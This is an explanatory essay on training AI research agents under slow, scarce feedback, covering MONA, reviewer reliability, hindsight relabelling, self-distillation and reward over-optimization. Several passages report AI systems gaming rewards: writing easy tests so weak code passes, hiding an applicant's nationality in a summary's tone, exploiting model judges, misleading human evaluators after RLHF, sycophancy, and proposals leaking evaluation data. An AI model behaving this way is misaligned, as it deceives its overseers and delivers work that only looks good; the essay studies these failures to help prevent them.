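Fu and colleagues don't give the total hours of human work. Running each training task once to its time limit would take 577 hours, but the two advisers could sleep and do other things during that time. The advisers' success suggests that experts can recognise when a long project is going wrong and help fix it. It doesn't show whether their ratings would work as rewards, because the model learned by imitation.

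### Approving a step without waiting for its result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action shares in all the rewards that come after it. MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, removes this connection. An overseer judges how much an action is likely to help with the rest of the task, and this approval is added to any immediate reward. The action never receives anything else:

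$$\text{ordinary credit} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad \text{MONA credit} = r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead, because the overseer approves of actions it expects to be useful later.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop agents from using one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent wrote correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the agent's reward for writing the tests depended only on their rating, so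 it gained nothing by making them easy. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The paper's two experiments with language models had only two steps each. Its longer tasks took place in a simple grid world, so MONA's value for projects with hundreds of decisions is still unknown.

MONA could also greatly reduce waiting, although Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this. If a reviewer rated each group of proposals within a day, the developers could complete 365 rounds a year instead of 6.5. They would have to base the reward for launching the full-scale run on approval alone, because otherwise the run's result would count as the launch's immediate reward. MONA also simplifies credit assignment, since each decision gets its own rating.

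A critic offers a similar saving, but it learns from how the agent's projects turned out, whereas MONA's overseer must not base approval on an action's actual results. Farquhar and colleagues tested removing this restriction in a task where the agent had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality. When approval depended on the decision that another model made from the summary, the agent learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone.

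The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn from a success the overseer didn't foresee. If the overseer dismisses an odd data mix that would have worked at full scale, training with MONA makes the agent less likely to propose it again. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to make such a move. This is a serious limitation for research, where unexpected successes may be the most valuable.

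Trainers could compromise by passing back rewards from only the next few steps, or by letting the overseer consult a prediction market or a team of researchers. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks it addresses are still limited. MONA's value for slow research depends mainly on whether overseers can predict which proposals will work.

### Do reviewers agree?

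Peer review provides a large test of whether experts agree. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A 2014 experiment gave similar results, with committees disagreeing on 43 of 166 papers.

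The two committees disagreed especially often about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. The developers in the eight-week example have a similarly difficult task, because they need to find the best 5% of proposals.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, conclude in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that reviewers disagreed because their assessments are subjective. If so, clearer instructions might help when reviewers apply different standards, but not when they can't tell how important a result will be.

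Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two committees can make the same mistake. Disagreement does limit it, though. The two committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If their random errors were independent of each other and of a paper's later success, the correlation between either committee's scores and that success could be at most

$$\sqrt{0.586} \approx 0.77$$

Reviewers could still make good forecasts, but this doesn't show that they do. The reviewers also had an easier task than someone rating a proposal, because they could read about finished experiments.

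### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ratings of proposals more directly. They took 43 ideas for research on language models that experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours per idea carrying it out and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or an AI system had proposed each idea.

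| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the human ideas at first, but their ratings fell much more after researchers tried the ideas. Human ideas then had the higher average on every measure, though with only 43 projects these final differences could be due to chance. The larger fall in the AI ideas' ratings is much harder to explain by chance.

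Early reviewers often assumed that a proposed method would work. Later reviewers could see when it didn't, and noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements. Six AI ideas had originally included ambitious studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic tests to save time and money. Excluding these six ideas made little difference to the results.

Early ratings also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between overall ratings before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few projects, and the 95% ranges are about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. The later ratings were also subjective, which would weaken the correlation even if the early reviewers were good forecasters.

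All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, so the study doesn't show how well experts can predict pretraining experiments. Still, it gives a good reason to check early ratings before using them as the main reward. A trainer who rewarded these ideas before anyone tried them would have favoured the AI ideas, whose ratings later fell the most.

### Are language models better raters?

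Language models can rate far more proposals than people can, but they often disagree with experts. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the majority verdict of three models scored 0.297 for agreement with the experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models and the experts had each chosen both plans equally often, that score would mean they agreed about 65% of the time. Faraday's judge also agreed only weakly with experts, and the experts agreed only weakly with each other.

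*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less weight than expert reviews do. Model reviews may therefore be more useful for checking steps than for predicting whether a result will matter.

Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict the results of experiments from records of past research. Such a model would learn from what happened instead of what reviewers liked. It would still have the same comparability problem as the surrogate index, because the agent may propose experiments unlike those in the records.

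### How useful is a weak rating?

A weak rating can be useful if its errors are random. Suppose a rating equals a proposal's true quality plus an independent error, and has a correlation of ρ with the true quality. To estimate how much a certain kind of decision improves proposals on average, the trainers need about

$$\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

times as many ratings as they would need exact results. With a correlation of 0.3, eleven ratings are worth one exact result. With a correlation of 0.1, the number is 100. Even a hundred hours of reviewing would probably cost far less than a full-scale pretraining run.

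The calculation fails if raters consistently favour the wrong proposals. Overall ratings of AI ideas fell by almost 2 points after researchers tried them, compared with 0.6 points for human ideas. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would have given a more precise measure of the early preference for AI ideas, but would not have corrected it. An agent trained on such ratings would also learn to produce whatever the raters overvalued.

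To find such biases, the developers need to compare ratings with real results, which are scarce. If a rater's forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with the results of a year's 52 full-scale runs, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.03 to 0.53, which would barely show that the rater was better than chance.

### The cost in expert time

Suppose experts spend an hour a week rating each of 1,000 eight-week projects. They would need

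$$1{,}000 \times 8 \times 1 = 8{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

which is full-time work for 25 people over the eight weeks. An hour per rating is realistic, since the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each short paper. They received $50 per review, so at the same rate the 8,000 ratings would cost $400,000. Having three experts rate every project would triple both figures.

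These costs are small compared with those of 1,000 full-scale pretraining runs. Weekly ratings make the most sense when the agent keeps making decisions throughout a project. In the eight-week example, the agent makes all its decisions before the run starts, so rating each proposal once would provide most of the benefit and take 1,000 hours in total.

Longer training would require many more hours of rating. Wang and colleagues' repository-building agents needed about 24,600 episodes, and weekly ratings of that many eight-week projects would take almost 200,000 hours. At that scale, the developers would probably have experts rate a sample and train a reward model to rate the rest. They would then have to check both the experts' and the reward model's ratings against the same 52 results a year.

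## Learning more from the few results that arrive

Pilots, critics and reviewers give the agent an earlier score, but developers can check those scores only against full-scale results, which are scarce. Developers could also try to learn more from each result, as Patel's entrepreneur did from her first company.

Suppose a proposal adds more program code to the training data and lowers the learning rate earlier than usual. It does well in its pilot, but the full-scale run ends with a loss 0.3% worse than the standard recipe's, so it scores 0. That score leaves out much of what the developers now know (the details are invented):

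- The proposal missed by only 0.3%.
- The run was ahead of the standard recipe until week five, when the learning rate fell.
- The loss on code improved by 2%, while the loss on ordinary text got worse.
- The agent had predicted an overall improvement of 1%.
- The logs contain two crashes and the agent's reasons for each decision.

A graded score would restore only the first of these. Researchers have tried several ways of training on the rest.

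### Relabelling a failure as a success

A hockey player shoots at the net and misses to the right. Ordinary reinforcement learning records a failure, but the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this idea into a training method:

1. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and attempts it.
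2. The trainers record what the attempt actually achieved.
3. They store the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the achieved outcome as the goal.
4. They recalculate the rewards, which makes the second copy a success, and train on both.

With this method, a simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly from pass/fail rewards. The same algorithm without relabelling learned none of the three tasks. Simple rewards for moving the object closer to its target failed too.

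In the eight-week example, the developers could change the goal from "lower the overall loss" to "lower the loss on code". The failed proposal then counts as a success, and the agent learns something about improving a model's coding. Whether this helps with the original goal depends on how much the two goals have in common. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) warns that relabelling still relies on exploration reaching the real goal, which becomes very unlikely when that goal is far away. An agent could therefore learn many ways to make small, specialised improvements without ever finding a general one.

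A robot's trainers can read the achieved goal directly from the object's position, but for a language agent, another model usually has to infer it. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers but chooses one just above the price limit. The comparison is sound, so a model writes a new request that the attempt satisfies. Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at web tasks and trained models to imitate the successes and the relabelled failures. On 200 unseen tasks, these models succeeded 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points more often than models trained on the successes alone. Models trained on the same failures without new labels did much worse, so the extra volume of data doesn't explain the gain.

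Discarding attempts with serious reasoning errors and requiring a second model to agree with each new label cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which relabels robot videos, also lets the checking model answer "unsure".

These checks don't protect against luck. Suppose the developers measure the loss on 20 kinds of text, and a proposal that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to improve each one. If the measurements are independent, at least one will appear to improve 64% of the time. Relabelling would then reward the agent for a chance result. Because relabelling chooses the goal after the data arrive, it lacks the protection scientists get from stating their hypothesis beforehand.

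### Writing lessons into the instructions

A founder can also write down what she learned and read it before the next venture. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automate this for language models, without changing any of the model's parameters:

1. The system attempts a few tasks with its current instructions.
2. The trainers collect its reasoning, its tool calls and any text the scoring software produced, such as error messages.
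3. A language model reads this record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites part of the instructions.
4. The system attempts the same tasks again. If its score improves, the new instructions join a pool of candidates.
5. The trainers test each new candidate on a separate set of tasks. They keep developing any version that is best on at least one task, so that a single early favourite doesn't take over.

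GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score on six sets of questions from 45.2 to 54.9, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per set. GRPO reached 48.9 with 24,000 attempts per set. GRPO did better on competition maths, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0, but it scored below the untrained model on one set, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

In the eight-week example, the new instruction might be "Before launch, check each kind of text separately." Writing it requires only one finished run, but testing it takes many more. GEPA used most of its attempts for testing. Even excluding attempts on the separate test set, it needed 79 to 737 attempts to reach its best results, which would take between one and a half and 14 years at 52 runs a year. The developers could instead test the instruction by asking the agent to rank old proposals with and without it, using projects that didn't contribute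 to the lesson.

Specific lessons sometimes work much better than general ones. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that combines relabelling with notes. In one grid-world task, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. An older method, Reflexion, produced a note about moving more efficiently, and notes of this kind did not improve performance. ECHO wrote out a route to the star. An agent that tried to follow 40 such routes reached the goal on 34 of them. But in a second test, where agents gathered information from simulated colleagues, Reflexion's general advice led to the most accurate answers.

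### Training towards what the agent would do now

The developers can also train the lesson into the model. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model as student and teacher:

1. The student attempts a task.
2. The environment returns written feedback, such as an error message.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback added to its input, rereads the attempt and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
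4. Training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities.

The advantage of each token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where x is the task, f is the feedback, y_t is the token and y_{<t} is everything the student wrote before it. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.15, its advantage is about −1.39. A token whose probability stays the same gets zero. In one example, the model has to list the numbers up to n and the feedback tells it not to include n. The negative advantages fall mainly on the part of the program that includes n.

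In the eight-week example, the teacher would reread the failed proposal alongside the record of the run. The words proposing to lower the learning rate early might become less likely, while the likelihood of the sound parts would barely change. This method produces an update even if all eight proposals in a group fail. Because the feedback can be any text, it can also carry more than the one bit of information in a pass/fail score.

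On 131 programming questions, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. Much of the benefit came from showing the teacher a correct solution from another of the student's attempts. After 60 training steps, the model reached 48.3% with error messages and solutions, but 39.9% with error messages alone. Research agents will often have only the equivalent of the error messages, because successes are rare.

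Hübotter and colleagues also tested nine questions that the model almost never solved. After 2,750 attempts, self-distillation had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts. On most of the hard questions, the teacher couldn't write a correct program at first, but its criticism still improved the student. Weaker models benefited less, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with GRPO.

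*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method in which the model writes a second answer after receiving criticism, then learns to produce that answer on its first attempt.

Feedback may also contain facts that the agent couldn't have known when it made its decision. If a storage fault ruined the run in week six, the teacher may lower the probability of a reasonable proposal. Trainers would have to remove such facts from the feedback, or the agent would learn to avoid good ideas that failed by chance.

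### Restarting from the middle

All of these methods analyse a finished attempt. Trainers can also return to a saved point and try something else. If reaching that point costs C_p and finishing from there costs C_c, *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) gives the saving from running K versions as

$$K(C_p + C_c) - (C_p + K C_c) = (K-1)C_p$$

In the eight-week example, the developers could save the model at week five, just before the learning rate falls, and run eight different schedules from there. That takes 5 + 8 × 3 = 29 weeks of machine time instead of 64, and the results arrive three weeks after the branch point. But all eight versions share the same first five weeks, so the developers can't use them to tell whether the original data mix was a mistake.

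*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to software tasks that can take hours. The system saves the agent's files and conversation after every turn. For each task, the agent makes two attempts from the start, then three more from a saved point in each of those. If both original attempts fail, the agent reads the details of the failure, chooses where to resume and writes the first new step. Training then teaches it to take that step without having seen those details.

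| Training of Qwen3.8-27B | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 |

*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that a restart from a random point takes half as long as a full attempt, so two full attempts and six restarts should take as long as five full attempts instead of eight. The actual time saving is about what this estimate predicts. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret because GRPO made the model worse on two of the three tests.

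Most of the benefit seems to come from understanding the failure. In a separate test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks on its first attempt and 85.8% after guided restarts. Hiding the details of the failed tests reduced the guided result to 53.1%. Without a suggested first step, the model solved only 49.6% after restarting, though it also ran fewer restarts. With four fresh attempts, it solved 68.1%.

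Trying one restart at a time also worked better than trying many at once. Eight restarts in a single round brought the success rate to 76.1%, while up to eight rounds of one restart each brought it to 91.2%, because the agent could learn from each failure before trying again. But if each round takes three weeks, eight rounds take almost half a year, compared with three weeks for a single round.

To use restarts, trainers must also restore the situation accurately. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) notes that even a full copy of a computer's running programs can't guarantee the same future when outside services are involved.

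### How long were the tasks?

None of these experiments comes close to eight weeks.

| Experiment | Attempts | Length of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, robot arm | At least 160,000 per task | About one simulated second |
| Relabelling, web agents | 3,500 | One web task, such as shopping |
| ECHO, grid world | 160 | Up to 64 moves |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 per set of questions | One question |
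| Self-distillation, hard questions | Up to 2,750 per question | One program |
| SPROUT, training | 8 per task in each group | Up to several hours |

ECHO used the fewest attempts, but its agents kept returning to the same ten small worlds, while a research agent would have to apply its lessons to new projects. Hübotter and colleagues leave long agent tasks to future work.

### Notes or weights?

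GEPA and ECHO keep their lessons in text that the model reads, while relabelling, self-distillation and SPROUT's training change the model's weights. A written lesson takes effect immediately, and people can read it and delete it if it is wrong. It can also remain useful after the model that wrote it is replaced. Instructions that GEPA developed with Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points. Lessons stored in weights take up no space in the model's input, but a bad one is much harder to find and remove.

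Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a model must eventually store what it learns in its weights. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computation to serve users, which does almost nothing to improve the model. This work exposes the model to things that training environments leave out, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He doesn't think a model can keep adding experience to its context indefinitely, and he suspects that compressing experience into weights helps people generalise. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he passes on Millidge's suggestion that many copies of a model could do different jobs, then pool what they learned in a shared model.

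Patel also gives the main reply, which is that although new employees often need six months to become useful, a model with a long enough context might hold all that experience at once. A reader commenting on the December essay suggests that agents could also learn on the job by keeping notes in files. Patel doubts that this will be enough, partly because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that models may get worse when their context is longer than in training.

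The test on nine hard questions supports Patel. When the model kept its feedback in context instead of training on it, it found a solution in 35.6% of cases, compared with 53.2% for self-distillation. But its context filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and it had to drop the oldest feedback. Slow research produces far fewer results. If the developers summarise each of their 52 annual runs in 2,000 tokens, a year of lessons takes up 104,000 tokens, which many current models can read at once. Notes therefore look like the better starting point for the eight-week example. Training the weights makes more sense once many agents have confirmed the same lesson.

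### When the explanation is wrong

Both approaches depend on having the right lesson. In the eight-week example, the record shows that the run fell behind when the learning rate dropped, so the agent might blame the new schedule. But the new data might have contained many duplicated documents, whose effect became visible at about the same time. If the two explanations fit the record equally well, the agent can't tell which is right by reading it more carefully, as in Zhang's example of the missing humidity readings.

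A wrong lesson can also stop the agent from running the experiments that would disprove it. If the instructions now tell the agent never to lower the learning rate early, none of its later proposals will do so, and no later result will contradict the rule. Self-distillation has a similar weakness, because the teacher can interpret feedback only through the model's existing beliefs. Relabelling is less vulnerable because it requires identifying what an attempt achieved, but not why it missed the original goal.

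The good results from software tasks may not carry over to research with slow feedback. In software, a failed test often points to the faulty part of a program, and the agent can check its repair within hours. A disappointing pretraining run comes with no failed tests to help locate the fault. Even in software, Liu, Wang and colleagues treat the agent's chosen restart points as hypotheses about where an attempt could recover, and a restart point can be useful even if the first mistake happened elsewhere.

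Restarting is the only one of these methods that can test an explanation with new evidence. The developers could return to week five, keep the new data and restore the usual learning rate. If the run recovers, the schedule was probably at fault. They might need to repeat the comparison, though, because randomness alone can reverse the result of a single pair, as *RippleCP* (2026) found when comparing coding agents from saved points. If the run doesn't recover, the duplicated documents may have done their damage in the first five weeks. Every version restarted from week five would inherit that damage, so the developers would need another eight-week run to test that.

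## When training rewards work that only looks good

Suppose the developers in the eight-week example train their agent on reviewers' ratings, and the average rating climbs from 5 to 8 out of 10. The agent may have learned to design better experiments, or it may have learned to write proposals that reviewers like. Until full-scale results come in, the developers can't tell which it learned, because the ratings would rise in both cases.

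*Plausible-looking work* is work that scores well with the evaluator for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. For example, a proposal might earn a high rating because it lists many careful-sounding checks, even though none tests its main claim.

Other problems can produce a high score followed by a bad result. An agent makes an honest error when it reasons well from good evidence and the run fails anyway. A proxy may never have been valid, as in the heart-drug trial, where the drugs did suppress the extra heartbeats but more patients died. Deception is deliberate only if the agent knows its claim is false and tries to make the evaluator believe it.

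Training makes whatever scored well more likely, so an agent can learn to produce more persuasive, plausible-looking work without ever trying to fool anyone. Asking the agent whether it is being honest may therefore not reveal the problem.

### Choosing the best of 100

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A simpler version combines the last two into one term, "appearance", which covers everything that affects the score except quality:

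$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{appearance}$$

Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. The agent writes 100 proposals, and the developers pick the one with the highest score. Its average quality is

$$\frac{2.51}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of appearance and 2.51 is the average maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution.

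| Standard deviation of appearance | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect judgement) | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

When appearance varies twice as much as quality, the winning proposal has the highest score in the table but the lowest quality. If the developers could judge quality perfectly, they could get an equally good proposal by choosing from about five instead of 100.

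Even so, the winner is better than an average proposal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that under assumptions like these, a higher score always means higher quality on average, because selecting for a high score raises both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. This can fail if appearance sometimes takes extreme values, or if the features that impress evaluators tend to come with lower quality.

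Training may do worse than selection because it changes the proposals that the agent writes. Selection can only choose from the existing range of appearance, while training can keep increasing it. An agent with limited time may also polish a proposal instead of checking it. Suppose each update raises average appearance by 0.10 and lowers average quality by 0.02. The score rises by 0.08 each time, so the update looks like progress. (These numbers are invented.)

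### What delay adds

If the developers launch a full-scale run today and update the policy daily using early ratings, they will make 56 updates before the first result arrives. By then, the average score in the invented example has risen by 4.5 and average quality has fallen by 1.1.

Launching a run every day wouldn't remove this gap, because each result would be for a proposal the agent made 56 updates earlier. Each time the agent learned a new way to impress reviewers, 56 updates would pass before any result could lower its reward for doing so.

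One result is rarely enough to reveal the problem, because most proposals fail anyway. Even if the agent's success rate had dropped to zero, the developers would need to see 59 straight failures to show that it was below 5%, which would take more than a year. Comparing validation losses instead of passes and failures would probably reveal a decline sooner.

Gao and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of what faster feedback is worth. They consider a reward model that trainers refresh k times with new feedback while the policy moves a total distance d from its starting point. Compared with a single round of feedback, the gain in true quality is

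$$\beta\, d \log k$$

where β measures how quickly the reward model loses its accuracy as the policy moves. For the same total movement, six rounds of feedback a year would give about 30% of the gain from daily feedback, and weekly feedback would give about 67%. The formula assumes that every round works equally well, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. Fresh feedback also doesn't reduce the effect of random noise in the scores.

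### How far can training push a learned reward?

*Over-optimization* means training so hard on a proxy that its score keeps rising while the final result stalls or gets worse. Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which answer in a pair this "gold" model would prefer. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true score.

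At first both scores rose, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much the trained policy's choices differ from the original policy's. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β determines how soon the decline begins. A similar formula described the results of picking the best of n answers. Gao and colleagues fitted it to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

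Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. In the eight-week example, one year's 52 results would give 1,326 pairs to compare by validation loss, and these pairs overlap heavily. The threshold may be different for research proposals, but training a reward model from scratch on one year's results looks unpromising.

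*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Longer answers are known to win approval they don't deserve, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

More recent work connects the safe amount of training to the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality can be at most

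$$\sigma_Q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ_Q is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence that the trainers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given task. If K is too small, the agent misses improvements that the data could support. Beyond roughly log(pM), further movement can't bring any more true improvement and risks over-optimization.

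In the best case, where p is 1, 52 comparisons allow a gain of at most about 3.1 standard deviations. A hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit to 4.3. A little feedback can therefore support a worthwhile improvement, but much more feedback adds little. A poor proxy may fall far short of these limits. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

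### Rubrics and model judges

Gao and colleagues studied over-optimization using general instructions to a chatbot. Trainers of research agents often use a rubric and a model judge instead, and over-optimization also appears with that method.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to give medical advice, using a rubric to set the reward. The model's score for covering the required content rose by 5 points, while its score for appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half of the untrained model's. The decline was visible only on criteria the trainers had kept out of the reward. Two judge models from other model families then compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did in nearly all of them.

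Such failures can arise even if the judge applies the rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates judges' mistakes from gaps in the rubric. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes, but the trained model could still score better on the rubric and lose in an overall comparison, because the rubric left out qualities such as precision and conciseness. A rubric for research proposals might leave out whether the experiment is worth spending eight weeks on.

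Better judges help, but they don't remove the incentive to produce work that only looks good. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with judges that reason before scoring produced better policies, as measured by a stronger judge. With enough training, though, even an 8-billion-parameter model learned to exploit weaknesses in much larger judges, so using a judge more capable than the agent is not sufficient protection.

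### Can training mislead people?

People may notice problems that a model judge misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval can also make work more misleading to human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's approval, usually through a reward model that predicts it.

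Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from either a general reward model or one designed for the task. For programming, it came from passing two simple tests, which imitated how people checked programs. Then 35 people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

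| Task | Change in approval | Wrong work approved, before training | Wrong work approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't being careless. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its faulty programs were harder to understand.

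A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on the size of this effect. They found that the software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. As a result, the policy usually couldn't learn to be right.

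Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model as the policy. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and over-optimization disappeared. When they used the newer model but withheld the full story again, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two experiments, but they found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also truncated.

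The original study is therefore weak evidence about well-designed training. It is still more relevant to slow research than the criticism might suggest, because a reviewer who rates a proposal before the run also lacks the information to know whether it will work. Developers can restore the missing parts of a shortened story, but they can't show a reviewer a result that doesn't exist yet. However, the reviewer usually has some relevant evidence, such as the pilot.

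Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In one conversation, it praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

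In a milder form, a model writes more persuasively without lying outright. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating after RLHF. But vague wording, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and selectively true statements all became more common on one of the paper's tests. A research agent with the same habits could make an inconclusive pilot sound like strong support for a full-scale run.

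### Running the experiments

The most direct way to stop rewarding proposals for being persuasive is to carry them out and reward the results. In experiments by Si and colleagues with 25-minute pretraining runs, a proposal earned nothing unless the resulting code worked, however well it was worded. They also trained an agent to propose better ways of teaching a small model mathematics. Over 40 rounds, the average accuracy of its proposals rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, with failed proposals counted as zero. The unmodified method scored 48.0%.

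As in the pretraining experiment, the best proposals didn't improve. The agent also reasoned less before each proposal as training went on. Proposals that followed longer reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so training favoured simple ones. The average result did improve, but research depends much more on the occasional excellent idea.

A different way of using the experiments' results did find better ideas, so the experiments weren't the only problem. Si and colleagues had stronger models read earlier results and propose new variants, without any training. One of these methods reached 69.4% on the mathematics task, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment.

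Real experiments can still reward the wrong thing if a proposal interferes with the measurement. During development, several proposals changed the language model in ways that leaked the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues responded by fixing the evaluation settings and using a separate test procedure that prevented the leak. In the mathematics task, they kept the scoring code where the agent's software couldn't change it.

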